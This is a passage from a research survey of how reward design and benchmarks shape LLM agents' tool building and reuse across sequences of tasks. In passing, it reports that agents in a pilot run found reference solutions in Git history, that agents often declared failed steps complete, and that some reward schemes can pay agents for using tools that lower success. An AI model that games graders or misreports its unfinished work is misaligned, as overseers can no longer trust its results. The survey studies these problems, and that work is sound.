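Later success is an indirect measure of a tool's value, because an agent can succeed without using the tool. SAGE, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), adds a bonus for reuse. It trains the agent on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In one pair, the first task is to message the user's parents and siblings who don't have an account on a payment app, and the second is to do the same for siblings and roommates. During the first task, the agent can write functions for logging in or finding contacts. Functions that run without error go into a skill library, and the agent can call them during the second task.

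Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the agent fully completes the first and second task respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let *u* be 1 if the second task uses a skill made during the first. The returns are

*R*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × *u*

*R*<sub>2</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> × *u*.

There is also a penalty of 1 for ending a task without writing any code. Leaving that aside, the work on the first task earns a bonus of 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses its skill. Let *p* be the probability of that happening when the agent builds the tool. Then

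Δ = *p* − 0.05,

and training favours building when *p* exceeds 5%.

Suppose that the agent would complete either task 60% of the time without the tool, and that building it lowers the rate on the first task to 55% and raises the rate on the second to 70%. If the two outcomes are independent, both tasks succeed 38.5% of the time. The condition then holds as long as the second task uses the tool in more than about 13% of those double successes. At 50%, Δ is about +0.14, and at 100% it is about +0.34. If any double success earned the same bonus, whether or not the agent reused a skill, building the tool would raise the chance of earning it by only 2.5 points, from 36% to 38.5%. Subtracting the 0.05 lost on the first task would make Δ −0.025. Wang and colleagues tried this alternative and a version with no bonus, and got the best task results from the bonus tied to reuse.

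Such a bonus can also reward a harmful tool. An agent that would complete the second task 80% of the time without a tool but only 60% of the time with it should not use the tool. But each success with the tool earns 2 points instead of 1, so the expected return is 1.2 with the tool and 0.8 without it. Using a tool raises the return on the second task whenever the agent is more than half as likely to succeed with the tool as it would be without it. The bonus for the first task doesn't require any improvement on the second either. SAGE therefore strongly encourages agents to build and use tools, and gives them a weaker incentive to check whether the tools help.

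Wang and colleagues also give a version for longer sequences, in which a task earns the bonus for making a skill if at least one later task succeeds with it. The bonus is the same whether one later task succeeds with the skill or ten do. Extra tasks still give more chances for a first successful reuse.

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, make tool-building a separate exercise. In their method, SMITH, the model sees four solved examples of a type of problem and writes a Python function, along with a short description of what the function does and what inputs it takes. An evaluator, which is a recent copy of the model being trained, then tries 16 other questions of the same type. It sees the description but not the code. If it answers *m* of them correctly through a successful call to the tool, the main return for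 building is

*R*<sub>build</sub> = *F* + *m*/16,

where *F* is 0.5 if the function and description have a valid, matching format and 0 otherwise. A tool that gives 12 correct answers in the right format earns 1.25. A separate score from a language model that judges the code and its description also enters training.

The test questions come from a harder range than the examples, so a function that merely fits the examples should score badly. SMITH therefore measures a tool much more directly than one or two later tasks could. In the running example, a tool that raised the success rate on each question by 0.10 would earn 0.10 more than one that didn't. There is no current task to neglect, so the 0.05 loss disappears. But the model also no longer chooses whether to build a tool, because the prompt always requires one and the test questions guarantee that it will be used. SMITH can teach a model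 to write general functions with clear descriptions, but it gives no practice in recognizing when a function isn't worth writing.

The size of Δ depends on how each method scales its returns, so the figures below don't reliably show which method trains agents to build tools fastest. The signs of Δ and the conditions in the last column are easier to compare.

| Method | Work that receives credit for later results | Δ in the example | When the return favours building |
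|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task RL | None | −0.05 | Only if the tool pays for itself on the current task |
| Seq-RL, six tasks | Everything done on the earlier task | −0.0275 | Average later gain exceeds about 5.7 times the cost |
| Connect the Dots, six tasks | Solving the earlier task and rewriting the hint | +0.075 for solving | Total later gain exceeds the cost |
| SkillRise, three tasks | Rewriting the skill document | +0.096 for curation | Any discounted later gain |
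| SAGE, two tasks | The first task, if the second succeeds with its skill | *p* − 0.05 | Chance of a successful reuse exceeds the cost |
| SMITH | Writing the tool | +0.10 over a tool without the advantage | Not tested; the prompt requires a tool |

### How strong the signal is

A positive Δ is an average, and individual attempts vary far more than the 0.05 and 0.10 in the example. Suppose that each task succeeds about half the time, that successes are independent, and that four of the eight attempts in a group build the tool. With Connect the Dots, the difference between the average returns of the builders and the other four then has a standard error of about 0.14 from chance alone. The tool's effect of 0.075 is about half of that, so the builders in a single group will often have a lower average return even though the tool helps. Over 32 such groups, the effect is almost three standard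 errors, so training should be able to detect it.

Learning to build tools is harder under Seq-RL. Even if building a tool doesn't lower the first task's reward, the later gain adds only 0.015 to the return, while most of the chance variation comes from the first task's result. On the same assumptions, the benefit would take roughly 1,600 groups to reach two standard errors, which is about one of the three passes that Froger and colleagues made through their training sequences. The calculation is rough and leaves out tools built during the later tasks, but it suggests that learning is slow with a weight of 0.15. It is also consistent with the small benefit they found from downstream credit, which was within the statistical uncertainty.

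State carried over from earlier tasks adds another kind of noise. All the attempts in a group begin the first task from the same starting point, but by the second task some have inherited a good tool and others haven't. Those with the tool will tend to score above the group's average, so training will often credit their work on the second task for an advantage created during the first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such attempts are not fully comparable. In theory the errors cancel out over many samples, but in practice training uses a limited number.

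### When building costs nothing

In the example, writing a general script lowered the first task's reward by 0.05. Writing one takes extra words and steps, but these lower the reward only if the training penalizes them or if they make the agent fail, for instance by using up its allowed steps. Seq-RL has no length penalty, so an agent that completes the first task equally well with or without the script loses no reward by writing it. Δ then rises from −0.0275 to +0.015. Later tasks had to gain 5.7 times the loss on the first task, so when that loss is zero, any gain is enough.

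Useless scripts also go unpenalized. A script that no later task calls doesn't change any reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages writing it. Downstream credit counts against leftover scripts only if they cause later failures, perhaps because the agent picks up an outdated one. An agent trained this way could learn to write far more tools than it needs, and its reward would not reflect the waste.

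The lack of a length penalty also removes part of a tool's benefit from the reward. Many tools save effort on tasks that the agent would complete anyway. If a script cuts a task from twenty steps to five but leaves the success rate unchanged, Seq-RL's reward stays the same. In the break-even condition, a return based only on success leaves effort out of both *c* and *s*. It will reward tools that prevent failures but not tools that only save time, even though saving time is often the main reason people write scripts.

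Some of the other methods do penalise effort. The Qwen3-8B runs in Connect the Dots penalised length, with a coefficient of 0.1, both for solving tasks and for writing hints. A long hint therefore has to bring enough later reward to offset its own penalty, while a hint that shortens later work can gain reward even if success doesn't change. SMITH penalises effort only when the model uses a tool. A correct answer after one turn earns 1.76 points, while one that takes four of the five allowed turns earns 0.6. This favours tools that give an answer in a single call. The build exercise has no such penalty, although a tool that is awkward to call will probably score worse on the 16 questions.

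### Learning to use tools without learning to leave them

Using a tool and leaving one behind for later tasks earn reward at different times. For example, an agent might find a working contacts script in its home directory. In some attempts it runs the script and succeeds, and in others it pages through the records by hand and makes a mistake. The current task's reward distinguishes these attempts, so training will teach the agent to look for old scripts and run them, even without credit from later tasks.

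Froger and colleagues' training gave the model many chances to learn this. Each six-task sequence started from a saved session of roughly 100,000 tokens, with the files and app data that the untrained model had left behind. All eight attempts in a group inherited the same material, so different ways of using it could be compared fairly. But the training did not update the model based on the work that had produced that material, so credit for leaving something useful could come only from the six new tasks.

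The version without downstream credit sets the weight on a task's own reward to 1, which removes that source too. If a script from the first task helps with the second, only the work on the second task receives the extra reward. The agent can therefore learn to use work from earlier tasks well without learning to leave useful work for later ones.

The agent might still build more tools for indirect reasons. Scripts that save more work on the current task than they take to write would remain in the workspace, and practice at using scripts could make the model more likely to write them, since the same weights control both. Neither effect would teach the agent to put more work into a tool when many similar tasks lie ahead. One way to measure the difference would be to give the same fixed agent the workspaces left by differently trained models and compare how well it does on the next task.

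## What models build, reuse and neglect without training on sequences

What models do without training on task sequences is the baseline for judging what that training adds. Froger and colleagues gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro the same tasks with and without resets. They used the models as released, although the developers may already have trained them on sequences of some kind.

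### The same tasks with and without resets

The first set of tasks came from GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on the simulated smartphone described earlier. Its Search tasks mostly involve looking things up, and its Execution tasks change the phone's data. The conversation, memory, files and application data all carried over from task to task, so if the agent made a mistake, such as deleting the wrong event, it stayed. The researchers ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never made a later one impossible. Only 95 of the 160 Execution tasks could share a phone under this rule. These and all 160 Search tasks formed 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks.

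The second set came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Froger and colleagues arranged 420 reported faults from 11 projects in the order of each project's history, which gave ten sequences of 40 tasks and one of 20. The harness restored the repository before each task, so agents could keep reusable work only in the conversation and the home directory, and not in the repository, where a programmer would most naturally put it. The researchers also removed the Git history because agents in a misconfigured pilot run had found reference solutions there.

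Each task also ran alone in a fresh session with the same grader. The sequential gap is the success rate in the sequence minus the success rate in the separate runs. The figures below give the separate result first and the sequential result second, averaged over five runs of each GAIA2 task and three of each SWE-Bench Pro task.

| Model | GAIA2 Search success | GAIA2 Execution success | SWE-Bench Pro success | Output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task | Python's share of GAIA2 tool calls |
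|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% | 14,600 → 7,900 | 2.1% → 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% | 31,300 → 25,100 | 9.9% → 15.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% | 31,100 → 12,600 | 2.6% → 10.9% |

DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average, although its loss on Execution was within statistical uncertainty. Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3. No model clearly gained in any of the three settings. What the agents left for themselves did not help them complete more tasks overall, though it may have offset some harm from working in a long session.

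Results also became less consistent from run to run. The share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. For GPT-5.4 on the Execution tasks, it fell from 47.4% across five separate runs to 33.7% across five sequential runs, while the share solved at least once stayed at 89.5%. This is probably because each sequential run develops its own history. One run may leave a good script on the disk and another a wrong assumption, and whatever is left carries over to all the later tasks in that run.

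### Where the savings came from

All three models did much less work per task in a sequence. They wrote 20 to 60% fewer output tokens and took 26 to 51% fewer turns. On SWE-Bench Pro they looked at 24 to 32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner. (The total cost falls by less than this, because the model has to read a longer history at every turn.)

Most of the savings on SWE-Bench Pro seem to have come from remembering the code rather than from saved tools. The harness summarized the conversation whenever it neared the limit of 200,000 tokens, and the savings shrank after a summary. In the two tasks before a summary, Opus 4.6 used 50% of the tokens it used on the same tasks done separately, compared with 60% in the two tasks after it. GPT-5.4 went from 78% to 94%, and DeepSeek v4 Pro from 29% to 46%. Savings from scripts should have lasted, because a summary leaves the home directory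 untouched, but an agent might also have forgotten that its scripts existed, so the inference isn't certain. Agents learned the code as a by-product of the earlier repairs, which required them to read it anyway.

Scripts mattered more on GAIA2. Nobody prompted the agents to write them, yet Python's share of tool calls rose in sequences for every model, and roughly quadrupled for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. This share includes every call that runs Python, whether the script is new or old, and the total number of tool calls fell, so the rise doesn't mean that agents built four times as many tools. If an agent makes half as many calls, for example, quadrupling Python's share only doubles the number of Python calls.

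A script can also help with the current task by keeping raw records out of the context window. When Froger and colleagues cut the window from 200,000 tokens to 32,000, Python's share rose even in separate tasks, where no script could be reused later. For Opus 4.6 it rose from 2.1% to 9.5%, slightly more than the rise from persistence alone. The other two models responded less to the smaller window than to persistence. In sequences with the larger window, the harness trimmed old tool outputs much more often than in separate runs, so the agents had an immediate reason to keep raw records out of the conversation there too.

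### The script that stopped at 130 contacts

Some of the saved scripts had errors that the agent might not notice. On a phone with 150 contacts, the script described at the start of this report would always miss the last 20. A task about someone among the first 130 would still succeed, so the agent would have no warning before it ran the script again.

Opus 4.6 wrote a better version, which kept fetching records until the count matched the phone's reported total. It then picked out Swedish contacts under 40, a combination that the phone's own search function did not support. The completeness check and the added search make it a good example of a reusable tool.

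Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 sequential task runs in which Python fetched records page by page. Runs whose script had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose script checked that it had everything. The limit may not have caused all of this 9.5-point difference, because they pooled the runs over models and tasks without adjusting for either. In sequences of Search tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 10.2 points more often than DeepSeek v4 Pro. If DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote most of the fixed-limit scripts and Opus 4.6 most of the others, a gap of about the observed size could appear even if the limit did no harm. Harder tasks might also lead agents to write different scripts. And because one saved script can serve many tasks in a session, the 1,574 runs are not all independent.

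The comparison also mixes scripts the agent had just written with scripts it had saved earlier, so it is better evidence about the quality of the scripts than about the risk of reusing them. An experiment could measure that risk by taking saved workspaces, correcting only the limit in the script, and rerunning the later tasks.

### Agents that must live with their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to build on its own earlier code, whereas in the sequential SWE-Bench Pro an agent never had to work with its own earlier repairs. SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. The agent writes a program for the first specification and then extends it as new requirements arrive. Its files persist, but every stage begins with a new conversation, so the agent has to work out from the files what it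 did before.

In the first stage of one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design. An agent that makes it easy to add languages in the first stage should have less to do in the second and fifth. This early work is an investment in the shared repository, much as writing a script in the home directory is an investment in later assistant tasks.

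None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages. Without the tests from earlier stages, the figure was 28.1%. Across the models, the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far complexity had piled up in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function a mass,

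mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function, so that each added branch raises it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the ten small ones have a mass of 20 each, so erosion is 0.5.

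Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts, and the share of lines that were duplicated or needlessly wordy rose in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. The agent had copied code instead of writing a single helper function, a small reusable tool inside its own program, that could have handled all seven.

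Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories, and it rose in only 53% of the repositories. The comparison is loose because the agents were quickly adding large features to new programs, while many of the repositories are established projects. Still, the agents' code was clearly more concentrated in large functions, and it got worse faster.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sets much larger assignments and uses newer models. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent gets two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. In another, it speeds up a cryptography library one part at a time, and some of the later parts call the earlier ones. The agent always continues from its own code, and in most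 tasks the grader retests the old behaviour along with the new.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. There were 38 tasks that no model completed. Across all nine models, a step that followed a successful step succeeded 70.2% of the time, while one that followed a failed step succeeded 14.1% of the time. Part of that difference surely comes from damage the agent left behind, since a defect from an earlier step can make a later test fail. But difficult tasks and weak models also produce consecutive failures, even when one step has no effect on the next.

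Separating the two requires also running each step from a correct starting point, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. Two related benchmarks, *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) and *SWE-Milestone* (2026), include this comparison. Zeng and colleagues also did not measure code quality, so their results show how often agents fail to keep a system working but not whether its design deteriorated.

### Whether untidy code is a failure to invest

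SlopCodeBench is weak evidence that agents don't think ahead, because its standard prompt gave them little reason to. The prompt was to implement a program that met the specification, and it included the sentence "That is all you need to do." The first stage contained no mention of later ones, so a human contractor with the same instructions might also have written the quickest program that worked.

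It is also unclear whether tidier code would have helped. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with passing the next (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per stage rose by about 11%. GPT 5.3 Codex passed the same number of stages with and without these instructions. If the aim is to pass the tests over a handful of stages, the break-even condition from the previous section doesn't obviously favour cleaning up.

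Two experiments measured more directly whether agents' code makes later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 series of three changes from real Python projects. They had each agent make the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. The agents succeeded 5.6 points less often on their own code, but two-thirds of the repositories they had modified already failed tests from an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all its earlier tests and didn't already contain the next change, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference within the statistical uncertainty. This suggests that the agents' disadvantage came mostly from earlier changes that broke the program rather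 than from poorly organized code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects, had an agent write them again, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to resolve a reported issue in either the rewritten project or the original. In most combinations of model and benchmark, it did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 points. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained this gap better than the usual measures of complexity, which explained little of it.

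The two findings can be reconciled, because code can pass its tests and still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover, and a later change may depend on those cases. Patel and colleagues also used issues that people had reported about the human-written code, which may have given that version an advantage. Neither experiment points to untidy structure as the main problem, but both include at most two later tasks, and the problems caused by a bad design may take longer to appear. The decline in code quality therefore shows that agents rarely improve the shared repository on their own initiative, but it doesn't show that this investment would earn them more.

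### Limited skill, long context or short-sightedness

An agent can also leave a poor workspace because it cannot do better or loses track of a long session. Either problem would produce many of the same failures as disregard for later tasks.

Zeng and colleagues provide good evidence that the agents have limited skill, particularly at judging when work is finished. For six of their nine models, the median failed step used only 24 to 37% of the available time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Even an agent trying only to complete the current step would have had good reason to use the remaining hours, because it was failing that step. Often the agent had tested the program only against its own understanding of the requirements, so a misreading affected both the program and its tests. One successful run of Claude Opus 5.5 instead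 built an independent suite of conformance tests from packages available on the machine and fixed the faults it revealed. Such a suite can be worth keeping for later steps, but this one was already useful in the step where it was built.

Agents are just as uncritical of work they inherit. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 workspaces in which one agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave each workspace to another agent with the original request, without mentioning the earlier attempt. On the repository tasks, Gemini-3.8-Flash succeeded 72.2% of the time from a clean start but 20.0% of the time from the inherited workspaces. GPT-6-Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5%. All five agents lost at least 20 percentage points, both on these tasks and on a second set involving whole machines. The size of the drop applies to work that looks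 finished but isn't, because the researchers selected workspaces of that kind.

These agents were capable of doing the work. They passed between 73% and 88% of the individual tests that the inherited code failed when they started clean, but between 14% and 48% when they started from that code. In most of the failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning. One agent read the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, and submitted without editing any files, although it had passed all 11 of the failing tests from a clean start.

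Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work, without checking that work against the request. No agent discarded the earlier attempt and started over. GPT-6-Sol was a partial exception. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, it identified the defect and tried to fix it, but did not succeed. The same trust in existing files could explain why an agent would run a faulty contacts script again. It also makes careless work more harmful, because the next agent is unlikely to catch the mistake.

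A long conversation can't explain these failures, since each agent started with only the request and the workspace. It can't explain the erosion in SlopCodeBench either, because every stage started a new conversation. But it may well explain part of the sequential gap that Froger and colleagues measured. They repeated the SWE-Bench Pro sequences with a million-token window, large enough to keep nearly all the history. Every model did worse, although keeping the history should have helped if the models had been failing because summaries lost information. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its separate result, Opus 4.6 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro 15.1. The models also put in less effort than before, so the long history may have hurt them by encouraging shortcuts as well as by making information harder to find.

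A smaller context window didn't solve the problem either. Limiting it to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2 lowered all three models' scores on separate tasks by 2 to 12 points. Under that limit, Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher on Search tasks in a sequence than separately, the one case in which persistence clearly helped. Saved scripts may help more when a model can hold less in context, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of remembered facts.

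Agents can struggle to use even a helpful record of past work. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 repair tasks related to earlier repairs. The model solved 26% without summaries of the earlier repairs and 34% when the researchers gave it the relevant summary. When it had to choose from the whole collection, it found the relevant summary for about a third of the tasks and solved only 22%. The differences are a few tasks each way, but they suggest that an agent can lose the benefit of earlier work by choosing the wrong summary.

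Limited skill and long context therefore explain much of what goes wrong, without assuming that the models disregard the future. But they don't explain why GPT 5.5, which could write tidier programs, didn't do so by default. Its prompt never said that the program would grow. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) comes close to testing whether knowing about future work matters. It compares agents that receive all the requirements at the start with agents that receive them one at a time, but having the full list also lets an agent do all the work in a single session. A cleaner experiment would give two groups of agents the same first task, tell only one group that related tasks will follow, and compare what they leave in the workspace.

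## Whether models choose which tools are worth building

An agent can build many tools and still invest badly. Suppose one agent writes a script for every kind of problem it meets, while another writes only three, each for a kind of problem that keeps coming back. The second agent gets more from each tool. Froger and colleagues observed agents writing scripts unprompted in long sessions, but we can't tell much from this about how well the agents judged which scripts were worth writing.

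To test that choice, a researcher has to make tools scarce. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) limited an agent to three tools for a long series of problems and left it to find out which kinds of problem came up often.

### Sixty problems and three tools

Each session consists of 60 numerical problems from eight hidden families, presented one at a time. In one family, the agent has to find who survives when people in a circle are eliminated at regular intervals, and in another it has to solve systems of congruences. The numbers and sometimes the cover stories change, so the agent has to recognize the underlying procedure. Agents seem to manage this fairly well, since only 22 of 478 attempts to run a saved script were on a problem from the wrong family.

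The agent knows there are eight families but not how common each one is. Three common families each supply about 17 of the 60 problems. The other five together make up 15%, so each appears about twice.

Building a tool earns one point for the current problem and one for every later problem in the same family. Passing earns nothing for the current problem but leaves the tool available to build later. The best strategy is therefore to build one of the three tools for each common family.

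Wang and Xu arranged the streams so that at least one rare family appears among the first three problems. An agent that builds a tool whenever it sees a new family still has a tool left to build when that rare family appears, so it always wastes at least one. It scores about 37 if the other two tools go to common families, but it averages 34.6 because it sometimes wastes more than one.

An agent that waits until a family appears a second time to build a tool for it loses one point per tool. If it ends up with tools for all three common families, it scores about 48. Sometimes a rare family repeats early and the agent builds one of its tools for that family instead. This lowers the average to 43.0, which is still more than eight points higher than without waiting.

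The main measure is first-sight commitment, the share of an agent's tools that it committed to a family the first time that family appeared. An agent that always waits for a family to repeat scores 0%.

### From coloured balls to working scripts

Wang and Xu presented the same 24 streams in four framings. In the most abstract framing, the agent draws coloured balls and may keep up to three colours. When it keeps a colour, it collects the current ball and all later ones of that colour. The second framing uses the numerical problems, and the agent claims or skips a family with a simple command.

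The third framing is the same except that each claim must include a Python function. The prompt asks for a correct function, but the score doesn't depend on whether it works. In the fourth, the agent writes real scripts. The harness tests them, and the agent can run them on later problems. It can also try to answer a problem by hand. The families appear in the same order in all four framings, so the same waiting strategy works in each.

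| Model | Coloured balls | Claim by command | Claim with code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models mostly waited before committing in the ball task, but mostly committed at first sight in the script task. First-sight commitment stayed low when the problems were numerical but the agent could still claim a family by command. For three of the models, it rose sharply when a claim had to include code. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed fairly selective at that stage and changed completely only when it had to write working scripts.

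On the second draw of one ball session, Opus 4.8 passed because it was "too early to commit a keep." In the script framing of the same stream, it wrote a script for the first problem. It did sometimes consider reuse. In another session, it wrote its first script before seeing whether the problem family would return, explaining, "I'll write a CRT solver script since this type may recur." (CRT is the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for solving congruences.)

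The percentages exclude tools that a model never built. GPT-5.4-mini wrote no scripts in 13 of its 24 sessions and only about 25 in total, so its 88% comes from a model that seldom built tools and was unselective when it did. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 used nearly all their tools in every framing, but the timing differed.

### Training a model to wait

Wang and Xu then tried to train a model to wait. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model that committed at first sight 74% of the time even with balls, and trained it on the ball game for 20 rounds of 25 new streams each. A second network, the critic, estimated the expected reward at each decision, so that each choice to keep or pass received its own credit. The critic was given the current colour's true frequency, which was hidden from the model being trained. Four pilot runs using GRPO with a single score for the whole session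 failed, as one might expect when a few good decisions have only a small effect on a noisy total.

The table shows first-sight commitment before and after the successful training run. The reworded versions replaced the balls with items such as coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver.

| Framing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 74% | 6% |
| Reworded versions | 65% | 3% |
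| Claim by command | 62% | 69% |
| Claim with code | 76% | 67% |
| Working scripts | 91% | 95% |

When the task used balls, the model learned to wait for a repeat rather than just becoming reluctant to keep anything. Before training, it kept 58% of colours on their first appearance and 57% of those it saw a second time. After training, it kept 3% on the first appearance and 60% on the second. The reworded versions use the same kind of drawing game, so success on them shows that the model learned more than a response to the word "ball". However, the differences in the last three rows are within statistical uncertainty.

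Two of those rows are also unreliable. When claims had to include code, the model failed to give a usable command on 46% of its decisions before training and 73% afterwards, and the harness counted each failure as a pass. The script framing had no such failures after retries, so it gives the clearest evidence against transfer. Under that framing, the original model wrote 50 of its 55 scripts at first sight, and the trained model wrote 52 of 55.

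Learning to wait didn't clearly help the model even with balls. Its score rose from 74.8% to 79.6% of the best score possible in hindsight, but the statistical interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 14.4. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model could learn to ration scripts, because the training didn't include any. It does show that a small coding model can learn a good rule in one kind of game and fail to apply it to another task with the same structure.

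### How costly it is to build at first sight

The advantage of 43.0 points over 34.6 depends on two facts that the agent isn't given: three families are much more common than the rest, and a rare one will appear near the start. Wang and Xu also calculated the expected scores for an agent that considers every possible mix of the eight families equally likely. It would average 36.7 points if it builds a tool when a family first appears, 37.0 if it waits for the second appearance and 35.5 if it waits for the third.

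The difference is small because a family that appears on the first draw already has about a 71% chance of being one of the three most common. A second appearance within the first few draws raises this to between 74% and 88%, which barely makes up for the point lost by waiting. So building at first sight is a reasonable choice given what the agent has been told, and much of the loss it causes in AllocBench comes from how Wang and Xu designed the streams.

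That doesn't explain why a model waits with balls but builds immediately with scripts, since it has the same information about the families in both cases. This inconsistency is better evidence of a problem than the points lost, which were modest for Haiku 4.5. It averaged 37.5 points with balls and 32.7 with scripts, while perfect hindsight would have earned 49.7. When Wang and Xu allowed five tools, it scored 51.0 and 51.5, so building at first sight didn't lower its score.

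They also tested whether Haiku 4.5 would respond to a charge for tools. With three tools available, they raised the charge for each one from nothing to 24 points, more than a tool could earn back in almost any family. With balls, Haiku 4.5 immediately kept 23% of new colours without the charge and 6% with it. With code, it immediately built tools for 97% of new families without the charge and 99% with it. Having to write code apparently made Haiku 4.5 ignore the charge when deciding whether to build at once.

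Yet Haiku 4.5 invested poorly even with balls. At a charge of 24 points, it should have kept almost nothing, but it kept at least one colour in every session. It lost an average of 33.4 points with balls and 38.5 with code. The abstract framing made it more patient, but it still kept colours that weren't worth the charge.

Unlike the other three framings, the script framing has no explicit option to pass or skip. The agent can only write a script, run a script or give an answer, so to save a tool it has to submit an answer worked out by hand, which will usually be wrong. A model trained to give correct answers might avoid that for reasons unrelated to investment. This could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol changed so sharply at the last step, but not why the other three models changed, since they had already done so while they could still skip.

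Both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, because the OpenAI interface Wang and Xu used did not support reasoning and tools together. They argue that this can't explain the gap, since the setting was the same in every framing. But the lack of reasoning might matter more in some framings than in others. The ball prompt asked for a sentence or two of thought before each decision, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote no visible reasoning in its script sessions. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 are better evidence here, because they wrote some reasoning in every framing and still built scripts immediately.

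Any difficulty agents have with budgets in AllocBench would be consistent with results elsewhere. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five frontier agents could estimate how much of a budget they still needed. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents tended to be more aware of the budget, but the correlation was only about 0.35.

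AllocBench's most important difference from ordinary work is its limit of three tools. A coding assistant can usually write as many scripts as it likes, so writing one for a rare task doesn't prevent it from writing one for a common task later. If it needs the script for the current task anyway, the extra work in the break-even condition is close to zero, and it makes sense to build the script the first time the task appears. Real tasks also fall into less tidy families, and a tool may only partly fit the next problem. AllocBench isolates one decision well, but an agent that fails there might still make good choices in a workspace where it can build tools freely.

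### Whether separate rewards explain the habit

Wang and Xu conjecture that the habit comes from penalties for long answers and from single-task RL on unrelated coding problems, which gives a model no reason to build tools for later. On this account, models fall into the habit when they have to write code, but not when they play a game with coloured balls.

This would make the apparent over-investment in AllocBench a failure to invest at all. The problems are nearly impossible for most models to solve without a script, so a model that acted only to solve the current problem would write one immediately, which looks like preparation for later problems. It would run out of tools after three families because it had not taken those problems into account.

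Wang and Xu have no direct evidence for the conjecture. They didn't compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether their training problems were linked. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they use reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but neither has disclosed enough to show whether those tasks share a workspace. The habit could also come from the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, since much published code solves only the problem at hand. The untrained Qwen model committed early even with balls, so something else must have caused this.

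Froger and colleagues trained versions of Muse Glimmer-30B on the same data, one on separate tasks and another on task sequences. Comparing these two would be a better test of the conjecture. If it is right, the version trained on sequences should be more selective in AllocBench's script framing than the one trained on separate tasks.

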